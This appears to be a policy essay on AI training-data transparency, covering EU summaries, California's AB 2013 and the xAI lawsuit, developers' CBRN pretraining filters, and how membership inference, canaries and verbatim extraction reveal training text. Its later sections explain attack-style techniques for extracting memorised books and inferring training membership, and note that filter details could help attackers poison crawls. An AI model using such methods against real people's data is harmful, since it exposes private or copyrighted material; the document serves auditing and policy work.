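| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
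| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI scored above C+ for transparency or C for usefulness. The best grades went mostly to small companies and public projects. Blankvoort and colleagues consider the Apertus summary a good example for other developers to follow.

The grades measure the quality of a document. The researchers could not check whether the answers were true because they had no access to private corpora. Aleph Alpha, which says it must delete its training data after use, received an A+ for transparency for its Kolibri-1 model. A developer can also get a high grade because it has little to disclose. Bria AI trained its Bria 3.2 model only on licensed data, for which the template requires almost nothing, and received a B+ and an A+. Only 17 of the 242 questions concern data processing, including those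 about copyright opt-outs, so even the best grade is weak evidence about a safety filter.

The scores also involve some judgment. One researcher scored each of the first five documents, and a second then checked the scores with the first. They recorded no disagreements, but their agreement would be more reassuring if they had scored the documents separately. Blankvoort and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet tested their choice of questions and weights with rightsholders, developers or regulators. The difference between a C and a C+ may not mean much, but the gap between Apertus and the large laboratories is too wide for these choices to explain.

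By January 20, 2026, the researchers had found only four summaries, plus a similar document from Microsoft. None came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published any in March. The count reached 39 by August 7, five days after enforcement began, and then doubled by December. By then all six large developers had published at least one. The timing suggests that the prospect of fines persuaded companies to publish, but they still left some questions unanswered.

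In August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported several gaps that also appear in the OpenAI and Anthropic summaries. It found that no developer had named the websites it crawled, and that most of those using Common Crawl did not identify the version. Mistral had not named its crawler, so site owners could not block it. At that point the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but by December it had also graded summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

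The December page also lists 46 models, 14 of them Google's, that should have a summary according to the lab's preliminary analysis, but for which the lab could find none. The number depends partly on how one reads the rules, because a developer may use one summary for several models if the contents would be identical. Google covers whole families of models this way, but the lab objects that models in a family can differ significantly. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lab accepts that Sol might not need its own if it was built from Luna.

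Some missing summaries may also be hard to find. The lab found OpenAI's on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. Four of IBM's Granite models are on the list of missing summaries, although IBM had the highest score ever in Wan and colleagues' transparency index. A developer can evidently publish a lot about its data without producing the summary the EU requires.

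### The case for a less detailed summary

According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January 2026 that they were still working out what the rules required. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* describes wider doubts about the scope of the rule on the top 10 percent of domains. If a crawler visited 10 million domains, the list would contain a million names. The developer could supply the list as a downloadable file, so its length is not much of an obstacle, but competitors could use it to improve their own crawls.

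The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the template as a balance between these interests. The Commission received more than 430 responses when it consulted on the rules, and later took comments from 111 stakeholders, including developers and rightsholders. Developers must name their main web sources, but they can keep the individual works and the exact proportions of the mix secret. Because the Commission already allowed for trade secrets when it required the list of sources, it is harder for a developer to justify omitting the list on those grounds. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reports that by January 2026 the Commission was questioning whether leading companies complied.

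The advocacy group Open Future thinks the Commission conceded too much. It had proposed that developers disclose exact figures for the size and composition of their datasets, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the switch to broad ranges. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) compares data disclosures to nutrition labels and argues more generally that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on what makes a disclosure effective.

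Strict enforcement by the AI Office would fix some of these problems. It could make developers publish lists of domains and perhaps the names of Common Crawl snapshots, but not removal or error rates, which full compliance doesn't require.

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 covers generative AI systems, including free ones, that are available to Californians and have been released or substantially updated since the start of 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. Popular AI counts 12 required topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, copyright and licensing, personal information, collection dates and the use of synthetic data. The law exempts some systems for security, aviation and national defense, but not small companies or open-weight models. It sets no penalty of its own, so the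 state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

AB 2013 requires somewhat broader disclosure about filtering than the EU template does. A developer must say whether it cleaned or processed the data, and why, even if the content it removed was legal. A company that removed text about biological weapons would have an obvious place to report that, but would not have to say how the filter worked or how much text it removed.

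The law also doesn't specify how detailed a high-level summary has to be. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, noted in January that the state's attorney general had issued no guidance. He found the statements from OpenAI and Anthropic general, especially OpenAI's. OpenAI's single statement covers all its systems and divides the data into broad groups, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Although xAI was suing to block the law, it also posted a statement, which names only broad groups.

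### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against it while the case went on. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4, 2026, and xAI appealed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, heard arguments on November 18. It had not published a decision as of November 28, according to Popular AI, and the law remains in force in the meantime. The appeal concerns only the temporary injunction, so even a ruling for California would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

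xAI's first argument relies on the US Constitution's ban on taking private property without compensation. Courts have held that trade secrets can be property. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company describing its datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

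California replied that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI had not identified any specific secret it would have to reveal. Bernal accepted that a dataset could in theory be a trade secret, but also criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that a company must identify a trade secret precisely enough to separate it from general knowledge in the field.

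xAI has a stronger point about older models. AB 2013 became law in September 2024 but applies to systems released from 2022 onward. Sokhansanj explains that a claim like xAI's depends partly on whether the company could reasonably have expected secrecy when it developed the information, and before 2024 it had no notice of this law. He also thinks that the statements from OpenAI and Anthropic could seriously weaken the claim. If California accepts such general descriptions as sufficient, xAI will have trouble showing that the law forces it to give away anything valuable.

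If California accepts vaguer statements from developers, its law is easier to defend, but auditors and everyone else learn less from it. The trade-secret argument is mostly about sources, though, and is much weaker against disclosing a removal rate.

The company's other main argument is that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. The outcome depends largely on which legal test the court applies. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. California considers the summaries factual information about a product, and courts apply a more lenient test to laws that require disclosing such information.

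Bernal took a position between the two. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, so the state had to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no broader than necessary. xAI had argued that the information would be of no use to consumers. Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use it, according to excerpts from the order published by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). But MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. At the November hearing, Danielle Forrest, one of the appeals judges, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

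Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling for xAI on this point could undo AI disclosure laws across the United States. Sokhansanj adds that xAI's reasoning could threaten disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental protection. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually defends free speech against the government, sided with California. The institute argued in its brief, described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that such laws help people make informed decisions about systems whose workings a few large companies keep to themselves.

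The Center for AI and Digital Policy, another group supporting the state, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against the use of AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It points out that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has removed such data unless they know something about the training data. That is a good reason to want disclosure, but AB 2013 would give auditors little of what they need, since a developer could comply by writing only that it filtered its data for safety.

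## What developers say about removing dangerous content before training

Developers have much more room to describe safety filtering in system cards than in legal summaries. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is more than 300 pages long, but most of it covers tests of the finished model, and only one sentence describes how Anthropic cleaned and filtered the training data.

### OpenAI's biology filter and what followed

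The most specific claim from a large developer is about gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. In the model card, OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing GPT-4o's filters for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI didn't explain whether the filters match keywords or score whole documents, where it set the cut-off, or how many documents it removed.

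An older filter's accuracy may also change when it is reused on a new corpus, because a classifier's error rate depends on the text it runs on. OpenAI describes the gpt-oss corpus as focused on science, technology, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. If that corpus contained more technical biology than GPT-4o's did, the filter would have had more borderline documents to classify, and any earlier test results might not apply.

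*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a companion paper on how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss by training it further, reports that OpenAI downsampled several biology datasets by a factor of about two. Downsampling means using less of a source, so a dataset that would have supplied 2 billion tokens supplies about 1 billion. This changes the mix of training data and, unlike a filter, cuts harmless and dangerous text alike. A fact that appears in dozens of papers will probably survive in the half that remains. The passage doesn't name the datasets, and the model card's paragraph on data doesn't mention the downsampling.

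OpenAI has since become less specific. For GPT-5, also released in August 2025, OpenAI described filtering to reduce personal information, and using a combination of safety classifiers and its Moderation API (a tool that flags harmful text) to help keep out harmful or sensitive content, such as sexual content involving minors. The training data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, has one sentence on filtering, which states that the data went "through our data processing pipeline, including to reduce personal information." The sentence doesn't mention classifiers or harmful content. OpenAI may still use classifiers to filter out harmful content, but a reader can't tell from this description.

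OpenAI makes another safety claim about training data in the Astra card's opening overview, where it attributes the model's better alignment (roughly, its tendency to act as its developers and users intend) partly to "the composition of our pre-training data". OpenAI might have removed stories about rebellious machines, added examples of good conduct, or done something else. The overview doesn't say what content OpenAI targeted or what rule it applied, so an auditor has nothing to test.

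### The same sentence in four Claude system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, says the company used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification." The June *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 repeats the sentence, and the September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 changes only its opening words. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each of these cards, found "no meaningful differences" in the training section for the November release (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

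Developers use classifiers to filter out weapons text, score quality and detect language, so "classification" could mean any of these. Anthropic doesn't say what the classification targets, so the sentence isn't strictly a claim that it filters training data for safety. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* lists the training data and methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed.

The rest of the June card gives some reason to doubt that Anthropic relies on data filtering to prevent biological misuse. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. It lists the protections it applies in response, and data filtering is not among them. The protections include classifiers that check conversations in real time, controls on who is exempt from them, a bug bounty program, plans for responding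 quickly to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and security against theft of the weights.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share weights. Fable is the public version, with extra safeguards, while Anthropic planned to offer Mythos's biology skills to vetted users. Anything removed from the pretraining data would be missing from both versions, so a company that wants to offer those skills to approved scientists has a good reason to put safeguards around the model instead of filtering the data. Anthropic could still have run a light filter that removed only the worst material, but the word "classification" doesn't show that it did.

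Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, may be a different case. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model is weaker at cyberattacks and biological threats "in part by avoiding relevant training". That could mean keeping documents out of the pretraining corpus, which would leave the model without the facts, or skipping practice tasks in those fields later in training, which might leave it with the facts but poor at using them. Anthropic didn't use the optional field of its EU summary to say which.

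Google and the Chinese developers don't offer much more. The filter Google specifies for Gemma 4 is for personal and other sensitive data. The safety score for JoyAI-LLM Flash was one of several scores. Islam and Zaman gave DeepSeek no points for describing how it processed the data for V4-Flash.

### Anthropic's filtering experiment

The fullest account of safety filtering from a closed-model developer is an August 19, 2025 blog post, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025). It describes an attempt at Anthropic to remove CBRN information from pretraining data without losing ordinary science. A classifier scored every document for harmfulness, and the team dropped those above a threshold and trained a new model from scratch on the rest.

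Anthropic researchers compared several ways of scoring documents. The method that needed the least computation scored each document by how densely it mentioned names from a list associated with CBRN weapons. Another used a simple statistical classifier that learned which words and word pairs are typical of harmful text. A third used a "canary" model that had been trained on harmful CBRN documents. If the canary predicted the text of a new document much better than an ordinary model did, the document probably resembled that harmful material. The researchers also prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, to flag anything that violated a written set of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, and trained a much smaller language model on labeled examples to do a similar task.

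To find out which filtering method worked best, the researchers needed documents labeled harmful or harmless. They had none, so they had Claude write them. The harmless documents were answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. For the harmful ones, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful answered questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test that could serve as a proxy for weapons expertise.

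Sonnet got the best F1 score, 0.96, and the small language model got 0.94. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It reaches 1 only if the classifier makes no mistakes. The team used the small model on the whole corpus because running Sonnet over it would have cost too much.

An auditor cannot work out from an F1 score alone what share of harmful documents a classifier misses or what share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. A score of 0.94 could mean that precision and recall are both 94 percent, or that precision is perfect and recall is 89 percent. The score also depends on how common harmful documents are in the test set. A classifier that catches 94 percent of harmful documents and wrongly flags 6 percent of harmless ones would score 0.94 if half the test documents were harmful. In a million web documents, of which 100 were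 harmful, it would catch 94 of those but also remove about 60,000 harmless documents. A stricter cut-off would keep many of the harmless documents but miss more of the harmful ones. An auditor would need both error rates, measured on real documents at the cut-off the developer actually used.

The next stage of the experiment showed that the test scores did not reliably predict the results of training. The team trained pairs of models, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data, drawing on a larger pool to keep the number of documents equal. Sonnet had come first in the earlier test, but when the team combined it with the small model in a two-step filter, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on WMDP. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the ones Claude wrote. Adding the list of names to the small model did not consistently improve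 results either, so they chose the small model alone.

At the chosen cut-off, this filter reduced accuracy on WMDP from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Random guessing would get 25 percent, so the model's lead over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the 33 percent reduction the post gives as its main result. Each score has a stated margin of 0.4 points, and within those margins the reduction could be anywhere from 25 to 41 percent. Scores on prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge and harmless chemistry and biology did not fall significantly.

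The effect was modest, since the filtered model kept two-thirds of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. The unfiltered model had also learned very little to begin with, so it is hard to predict how the same filter would affect a frontier model. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models to 50 percent on the biology part of WMDP, which left more room for a filter to lower the score.

Chen's team also used WMDP at every step. They made the harmful test documents from its questions, and picked the filter and the cut-off after seeing how each affected the WMDP score. A filter chosen this way may work better on WMDP than on dangerous knowledge in general.

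The post doesn't say how much of the data the filter removed, or estimate how many dangerous documents the corpus contained or how many stayed in. The researchers read samples of what the filter had flagged and found that they matched the target, which is evidence of good precision, but they don't report a similar search through what the filter kept. They describe the size of the models only as "medium", and for the constitution they refer readers to an example in an earlier paper. They leave for future work whether further training could restore the missing knowledge.

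Chen and colleagues also don't say that Anthropic trained any released model this way. They describe removing information from "our models' pretraining data", which could suggest Claude, but all the results come from unnamed models trained for the comparison. The training sections of the Fable and Mythos cards from June and September 2026 don't mention the work. The post is good evidence that Anthropic can filter its data, but it provides no information about what is in the data for any Claude model.

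*Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, a later paper by researchers from Anthropic and Stanford, reports removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, with medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. For a model with 1.8 billion parameters, the filtering slowed the learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have. A developer using this method could filter heavily without removing any whole documents, so it would have to report the share of tokens removed.

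### The claims against the five elements

The table compares what each developer wrote about filtering when describing its training data. The last two rows are research projects.

| Model or project | Target | Rule | Amount removed | Residual | Model and stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Harmful content, especially "hazardous biosecurity knowledge" | GPT-4o's CBRN filters, not described | Missing, though OpenAI roughly halved some biology datasets | Missing | Models named; pretraining |
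| GPT-5 | Personal information; harmful content, including sexual content involving minors | Moderation API and safety classifiers | Missing | Missing | Models named; no stages |
| GPT-6 Astra | Personal information | "Data processing pipeline" | Missing | Missing | Model named; no stages |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and version 5.1 | Missing | "Deduplication and classification" | Missing | Missing | Models named; training in general |
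| Chen and colleagues | CBRN weapons information | Classifier described, with its cut-off | Missing | Missing | Unnamed experimental models; pretraining |
| O'Brien and colleagues (stricter filter) | Stand-ins for biological-threat knowledge | Blocklist, with code released | 8.42 percent of pretraining documents, 9.36 percent in the next stage | Tests of the filter in an appendix | Models named and released; both stages |

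In the 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues judged that no developer had said precisely what it filtered, how, how much it removed and how well the filter worked. That is still true of what OpenAI and Anthropic publish about their training data in late 2026. In the first four rows, the most detailed claim about a released model is still the one about gpt-oss, which is 16 months old. Chen and colleagues gave more detail about how the filter worked and what it achieved, but for models that nobody outside Anthropic can use.

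O'Brien and colleagues' work weakens the argument that fuller reporting is impractical. Their more elaborate filter, which sent documents with blocklisted terms to a classifier for a second check, used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training and ran in about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors. They knew the removal rates because any program that drops documents can count them. However, they had no product to protect, so they had less to lose by being open than OpenAI would.

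### Abuse images, test questions and personal information

Developers also say they remove child sexual abuse material, personal information and questions from public tests. Some of these claims are easier to check than claims about weapons, because someone outside the company keeps a list of what should be removed.

Child-protection groups such as the Internet Watch Foundation maintain lists of hashes of known abuse images. An auditor with access to a set of training images could compare their hashes with these lists without viewing the images, and would find no matches if the developer had removed everything on the lists. The test can't detect written material or images that the groups haven't already found. For GPT-5, OpenAI mentioned only its Moderation API and classifiers, whose error rates are as hard for outsiders to know as those of a biology filter. In its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra,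 OpenAI mentions hash-matching only as a possibility.

Test questions have the best public reference, because anyone can download many of the tests. Training on the questions inflates a model's score, a problem known as contamination. A developer can search its corpus for every question and publish how many it found before and after filtering. Meta did some of this for Llama 3.1. The card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on contamination that separately covers the SWE-bench coding tests and two tests of reasoning about images. Developers have a commercial reason to do this, since customers discount scores they think are inflated. A search for exact wording will miss paraphrases and translations, so a count of zero doesn't prove that the model wasn't trained on the material.

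Anthropic also includes a blocklist that it used for a test called Humanity's Last Exam in the appendix to each of its three 2026 cards from April, June and September. Publishing a list of terms from a weapons filter would be riskier, but the cards have room for the number of documents that such a filter removed.

Personal information is the hardest of these to check. Nobody has a list of all the personal information on the web, and compiling one would be a serious invasion of privacy. OpenAI says it filters data to "reduce" such information but doesn't say by how much. An individual could look for their own address in a corpus only if the developer let them search it.

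Claims about dangerous biology fall somewhere in between. WMDP provides public questions that outsiders can use to test a finished model. Researchers who register can also get a collection of 24,453 biology documents, which O'Brien and colleagues used to draw up their blocklist. A developer could run its own filter on that collection and publish the share it caught. This would measure the filter's recall on a shared reference without revealing anything about the developer's corpus. It wouldn't show how the filter handles other kinds of dangerous text, and a developer that had built its filter from the same documents would get an unfairly high score.

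### The case for saying little

The main argument for keeping the details of safety filters in particular secret is that they could help attackers. Anthropic publishes a redacted version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its safety goals. It says it removed passages for reasons including "protecting sensitive IP" and not telling threat actors too much about its current protections. The full version goes to its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board.

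This argument is strong for safeguards that operate while people use a model, because an attacker who knows how a classifier evaluates conversations can rephrase a request until it gets through. A pretraining filter runs before the model is released, and rephrasing can't recover a document that was left out of training. Some details would still be dangerous to publish. Readers could learn about hazardous subjects from a blocklist, and they could work out what to ask the model from a description of what the filter tends to miss. Either could also help someone plant harmful text in a future crawl. The removal rate would be of little use to any of these people. An estimate of how much dangerous content remained might encourage an attacker to try, but the attacker could learn more by questioning the model.

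Competition does not explain very well why Chen and colleagues left out the percentage of documents removed. It is a reasonable argument for protecting a filter's design, since a badly designed filter can leave a model without useful scientific knowledge. But they had already published which classifier worked best, where they set the cut-off and how the trade-off looked at other settings, and a rival would learn more from those details than from the percentage. Copyright is a reason to keep the removed documents private, but not the percentage.

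Developers probably also avoid precise claims for a simpler reason that they don't give, which is that a precise claim can turn out to be wrong. If a company estimated that 2 in every 100,000 retained documents were dangerous, an auditor could later find that the rate was 20, and the company would have to explain the difference to customers and perhaps to a court. Writing only that it used several filtering methods avoids that risk. Neither the EU template nor California's law requires such a figure, so a developer that volunteers one takes on the risk without any legal benefit.

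## What a released model reveals about the text it was trained on

Developers disclose little about what they remove from their training data, but a released model is evidence of what they kept. Training a model to predict its corpus leaves faint statistical traces of some texts in the model and nearly complete copies of a few. An auditor who suspects that a particular document was included can look for these traces without seeing the corpus.

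The basic method is membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) studied it as a privacy attack, in which someone who can only query a model tries to learn whether it was trained on a particular person's record. Researchers still call these tests attacks, although auditors and copyright owners now want to use them too.

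### From a loss to a verdict

The simplest test relies on the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The tester takes the probability of the token that really does come next and averages the negative logarithms over all n tokens:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

The loss would be 0.69 if the model gave each correct token a probability of 50 percent, and 0.11 at 90 percent. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so the tester guesses that any text with a loss below a chosen threshold was in the corpus.

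Loss also depends on how predictable a text is. A model may have a low loss on a page of stock phrases it never trained on and a high loss on a list of chemical names it did train on. Testers therefore adjust the score. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) compares the plain loss with several alternatives. A tester can subtract the loss that another model, called a reference model, gives the same text, or divide the loss by the text's compressed size. Other scores compare the text with slightly altered copies of itself, or use only the tokens with the lowest probabilities.

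Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced a much stronger test, the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA. The tester trains many reference models on random subsets of similar data, so that some of them train on the text in question and others don't. The losses of the two groups form two bell curves, and the tester works out which curve fits the target model's loss better:

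ratio = p(target's loss | models that trained on the text) / p(target's loss | models that did not)

A ratio far above 1 suggests that the text was in the corpus.

All these scores require the model's token probabilities, which downloaded weights provide but a chat interface usually doesn't. To use LiRA, the tester must also know enough about the model's design and data to train imitations of it.

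### Accuracy and false accusations

Average accuracy is a poor measure of such a test. Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary tests. The first is always right about a known 0.1 percent of people and guesses about the rest, while the second is right about each person 50.05 percent of the time. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first can establish anything about a particular person. In an experiment with an image classifier, the plain loss test was right 60 percent of the time overall. Among the 1 percent of images with the lowest losses, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48 percent of the time.

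They recommend reporting a test's true-positive rate (the share of training texts it correctly flags) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of other texts it wrongly flags). *LeakBoost* (2026) describes this as the convention in recent work. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 documents, 100 of which were in the corpus, and the test correctly flags 50 of those. With a false-positive rate of 5 percent, it would also wrongly flag 495 documents. With a rate of 0.1 percent, it would wrongly flag only about 10.

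### Near-chance results on language models

Duan and colleagues ran five tests for whether a text was in the training data of the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. They could check the results because the models' training corpus, the Pile, is public and has a held-out portion. They measured success mainly by AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random training text above a random text not used in training. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. No test scored above 0.6 on any source except GitHub code. On Wikipedia articles, with the largest model, the plain loss had an AUC of 0.516, and the best adjusted score had an AUC of 0.579.

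One reason is that developers train on enormous corpora and go through most of the text only about once, so a single document has little effect on the model. Different documents also share a lot of text. In biomedical papers from outside the corpus, an average of 41 percent of the seven-word sequences appeared somewhere in the training data. An auditor checking a biology filter would be testing similar papers.

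Earlier studies had reported AUCs above 0.7, but some of them had compared texts old enough to be in the corpus with texts published after the model's data cutoff. To test the effect of this gap in dates, Duan and colleagues replaced their Wikipedia articles from outside the corpus with ones from August 2023 or later. The best AUC for the same model rose from 0.579 to 0.796, because the test was now partly detecting the articles' age. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that simple methods that never query the model can reliably separate the two groups in such comparisons. For example, an article that mentions an event in 2023 can't have been in a corpus from 2020.

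These tests might have failed only because researchers lacked the compute to run LiRA on language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by training more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on parts of C4. When they trained the target model in a typical way, with one pass over an amount of text suited to its size, LiRA's AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 on a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 on the largest model.

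The verdicts on individual documents were also unstable. For many documents, the chance of a correct verdict was close to 50 percent, and the verdict could change if the researchers retrained the model with the data in a different order. Of the 1,000 documents with the highest scores, 713 had been in the training data, compared with about 500 expected from guessing, but the other 287 were false positives.

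Repetition made detection easier. When the researchers trained a small model twice on half of the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Documents seen late in training were also easier to detect than those seen early. The Olmo 3 team repeated some high-scoring pages up to seven times and saved selected data for the final stages, so these tests would probably work better on that material than on an average web page. But Hayes and colleagues tested models that are tiny by current standards, and the AUC didn't change steadily with model size, so the results are only a rough guide to frontier models.

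Researchers still described the problem as hard in 2026. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) proposes a new correction to the score but lists the same obstacles: huge corpora, brief exposure and duplication. New benchmarks for these tests include *CheckMIABench* (2026) and *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which controls for confounders (differences other than membership between the two groups of texts). *WildTrace* (2026) covers detecting data from post-training, the stages after pretraining.

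Even tests with better scores would be limited by checking only for an exact text. When Duan and colleagues replaced a single token in a training text at random, the tests usually classified the altered text as new. An auditor could therefore miss a dangerous protocol if the corpus contained a slightly different edition from the one tested.

### Why an unusual loss is not proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that even a much better test could not prove that a developer trained on a particular text. Proof requires a known false-positive rate, which here is the chance of an equally suspicious result if the developer had trained the model without the text. Measuring that rate would require retraining the model many times without the text. Outsiders don't know the rest of the corpus or the exact training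 procedure, and couldn't afford to repeat the training if they did.

Testers have tried to estimate the rate from other texts, but Zhang and colleagues find a flaw in each approach. Texts from after the data cutoff differ in date and topic from the texts being tested. Comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this difference, but it limits the test to documents from a short period, and the developer may have stopped collecting from that source months earlier.

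Comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts doesn't reliably show whether a model was trained on that text. The author could have published any of the drafts, but publishing one leads other websites to discuss it. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. Even if a developer removed every page of the books from its corpus, the model would still give "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne" because of the reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles.

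The same could happen if a developer filtered out a well-known virology paper but kept articles that quote it. The paper might have an unusually low loss, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the filter had failed. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes how a developer could respond in court. Membership inference tests often flag texts that closely resemble a training text, so the developer could demonstrate those errors to the judge and discredit the auditor.

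A weak test can still help an auditor decide which texts to examine. Zhang and colleagues accept membership inference for shortlisting texts for more laborious checks, since a false positive then only creates some extra work.

### Random strings and watermarks

The false-positive rate becomes easy to calculate if someone plants random text before the developer collects it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. Later, the publisher calculates the model's loss on the real number and on the other numbers it might have drawn, and ranks them all. If the developer never trained on the article, the real number is no different from the others and could land anywhere in the ranking. The chance that it lands among the k lowest of N possible numbers is therefore at most

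false-positive rate = k / N

If the real number ranks in the lowest 1 percent, the publisher can accuse the developer with at most a 1 percent risk of a false positive. The test doesn't require retraining the model. Researchers call these planted strings canaries, which are unrelated to the "canary" model in Anthropic's filtering experiment.

An auditor has to plant a canary before developers collect the text, and needs the model's token probabilities to test for it later. The string must be meaningless, so that nobody quotes it, and must survive data cleaning. Zhang and colleagues give an example of one hidden in a page's code, which text-extraction software might discard. A string that appears only once may also affect the model too little to detect. Still, an outsider could put canaries on pages that a developer's stated filter ought to remove. If a test detected one in the model, that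 would be strong evidence that the filter had missed the page.

The owner of a text can also watermark it by favoring words from a secret, randomly chosen list. A model that trains on enough of this text learns to favor the same words, and the owner can detect this by counting them in the model's output, without needing the model's probabilities. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which watermarking worked when as little as 5 percent of the training text had a watermark. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 5 percent is 500 billion tokens, far more than most publishers own.

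### Copying out whole books

Zhang and colleagues also accept verbatim extraction as evidence, meaning that a tester gets the model to reproduce the text. Most passages could continue in so many plausible ways that a model is very unlikely to produce a long exact match by chance. The false-positive rate is roughly the number of prompts the tester tries divided by the number of plausible continuations. This estimate assumes that the continuations are about equally likely, so it applies only to distinctive text. It doesn't apply to a model continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", because a model could do that without having trained on that exact sequence.

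Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tried to extract 200 books from 14 models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta and other developers used for training. The researchers moved a window of 100 tokens through each book, about 10 characters at a time. At each position, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

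p = p(token 51) × p(token 52) × … × p(token 100)

p is the product of each token's probability given everything before it in the window. If every token had a probability of 90 percent, p would be only about 0.5 percent. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1 percent.

To check for false positives, the researchers tested books from 2025, which were too new to be in Llama 3.1's training data. Only copyright notices and popular quotations passed the threshold. They also tested Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books. From that model, they could extract only four small parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, including verses from the King James Bible and a quotation from a Barack Obama speech.

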